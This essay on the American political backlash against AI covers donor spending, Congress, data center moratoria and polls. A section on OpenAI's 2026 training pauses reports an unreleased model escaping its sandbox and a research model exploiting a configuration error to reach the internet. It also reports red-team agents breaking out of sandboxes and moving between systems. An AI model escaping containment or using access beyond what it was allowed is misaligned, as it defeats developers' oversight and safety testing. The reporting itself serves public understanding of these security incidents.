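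How the industry's own donors have spent their money is better evidence that AI has become a political liability. Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns, fought over AI in the primaries. Leading the Future, whose funders include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed candidates friendly to the industry. Public First, which has ties to Anthropic, supported stricter rules. Together they spent $50.7 million and then largely stopped. An analysis by The Intercept, summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Since they had raised so much money to influence elections, they presumably had a strong reason not to spend it.

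Individual donors were less cautious. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly all the statewide races.

The new Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but it probably can't slow AI by law. The White House prefers to let the industry regulate itself, and President Trump has accused towns that block data centers of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Until his term ends in January 2029, most binding restrictions in the United States will have to come from states and towns, which can block a data center but have much less say over what companies do with computers elsewhere.

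### Pauses at OpenAI

The companies have held back too, most clearly in OpenAI's two pauses in 2026. The first came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test a system. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for models OpenAI was preparing to release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

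In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on October 1 after an eleven-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains these models without internet access.

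The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI still made some progress during them, but if its models' time horizon doubles every four months, even a complete stop would have set it back by about a fifth of one doubling. Other companies kept working, and the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic happened in the same months.

OpenAI made these pauses to fix a problem and had no reason to wait once it had done so. It never proposed to give up the technology. The pauses count slightly against Vinge's view that competition makes holding back pointless, because a leading company twice stopped its most valuable work while its rivals continued. But both were short enough that OpenAI risked little.

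More pauses seem likely. In late October, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. If models find new ways out faster than engineers can close them, the pauses could become longer and more frequent. A company might then go much of the year without training models, even though it never decided to stop.

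### Reach and duration

A stop would count as turning away from AI only if it included everyone able to continue and it lasted. The American backlash is far from including everyone. It has stopped at most about a fifth of new construction in one country, and builders can go elsewhere. When New York announced its pause, the data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that investment would probably leave the state (*New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*, 2026). After the election, Google announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, which Cato links to the opposition at home. The vote can hardly have caused the expansion, because such projects take time to plan, but it shows that a company shut out of Ohio can build abroad.

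China matters more than Malaysia because it could continue AI research whatever Americans decided. If Chinese opinion is even close to the Ipsos figure, a popular movement to stop AI is unlikely to start in China soon. American towns that reject data centers would then slow the United States relative to China, and the industry's defenders are bound to use that argument against them.

How long the opposition lasts depends partly on the reasons for it. People who object to their electricity bills may drop the objection if someone else pays. New York is trying this with draft guidelines that suggest developers contribute $1 million to the local community for each megawatt of power they need, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting* (2026). By Cleanview's figures, a megawatt of new capacity costs between $26 million and $40 million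 to build and equip, so the contribution would add only about 3 or 4 percent. An industry that expects large profits can afford that. If the payments satisfy most towns, the moratorium will have made local opposition much less of a threat to data centers, while adding slightly to their cost.

Concessions on costs and water may not satisfy most towns. In Gallup's March survey, 78 percent of people who worry about the environment opposed a local data center, but so did 52 percent of those who don't. A developer that solved every environmental problem might therefore still face a small majority against it. Among people who aren't worried about energy prices, opposition was even higher, at 65 percent. Some of these people may simply not want a large building nearby, and others may dislike AI itself or the companies behind it. These objections are harder for developers to resolve, and nobody has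 yet measured how strongly people would hold them if concerns about costs and water were settled.

The opposition is also very recent. Most Americans had no opinion about data centers two or three years ago, and support for a local one has fallen by more than half within months. Opinion could reverse just as fast, for example if the centers brought jobs or the economy weakened. It could also harden into something like the decades-long opposition to nuclear power. The first real test will come in 2027, when the new governors have to decide whether to impose the pauses they promised and New York has to decide whether to end its own.

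There is almost no sign that this reflects a wider rejection of technology. Opposition to nuclear plants is ten points below its peak, even though the same people are more hostile than ever to data centers. More than a third of American adults own a smartwatch, and about as many have a smart speaker. New York refuses to approve data centers for AI, but its order exempts centers used mainly for medical care or research, including quantum computing.
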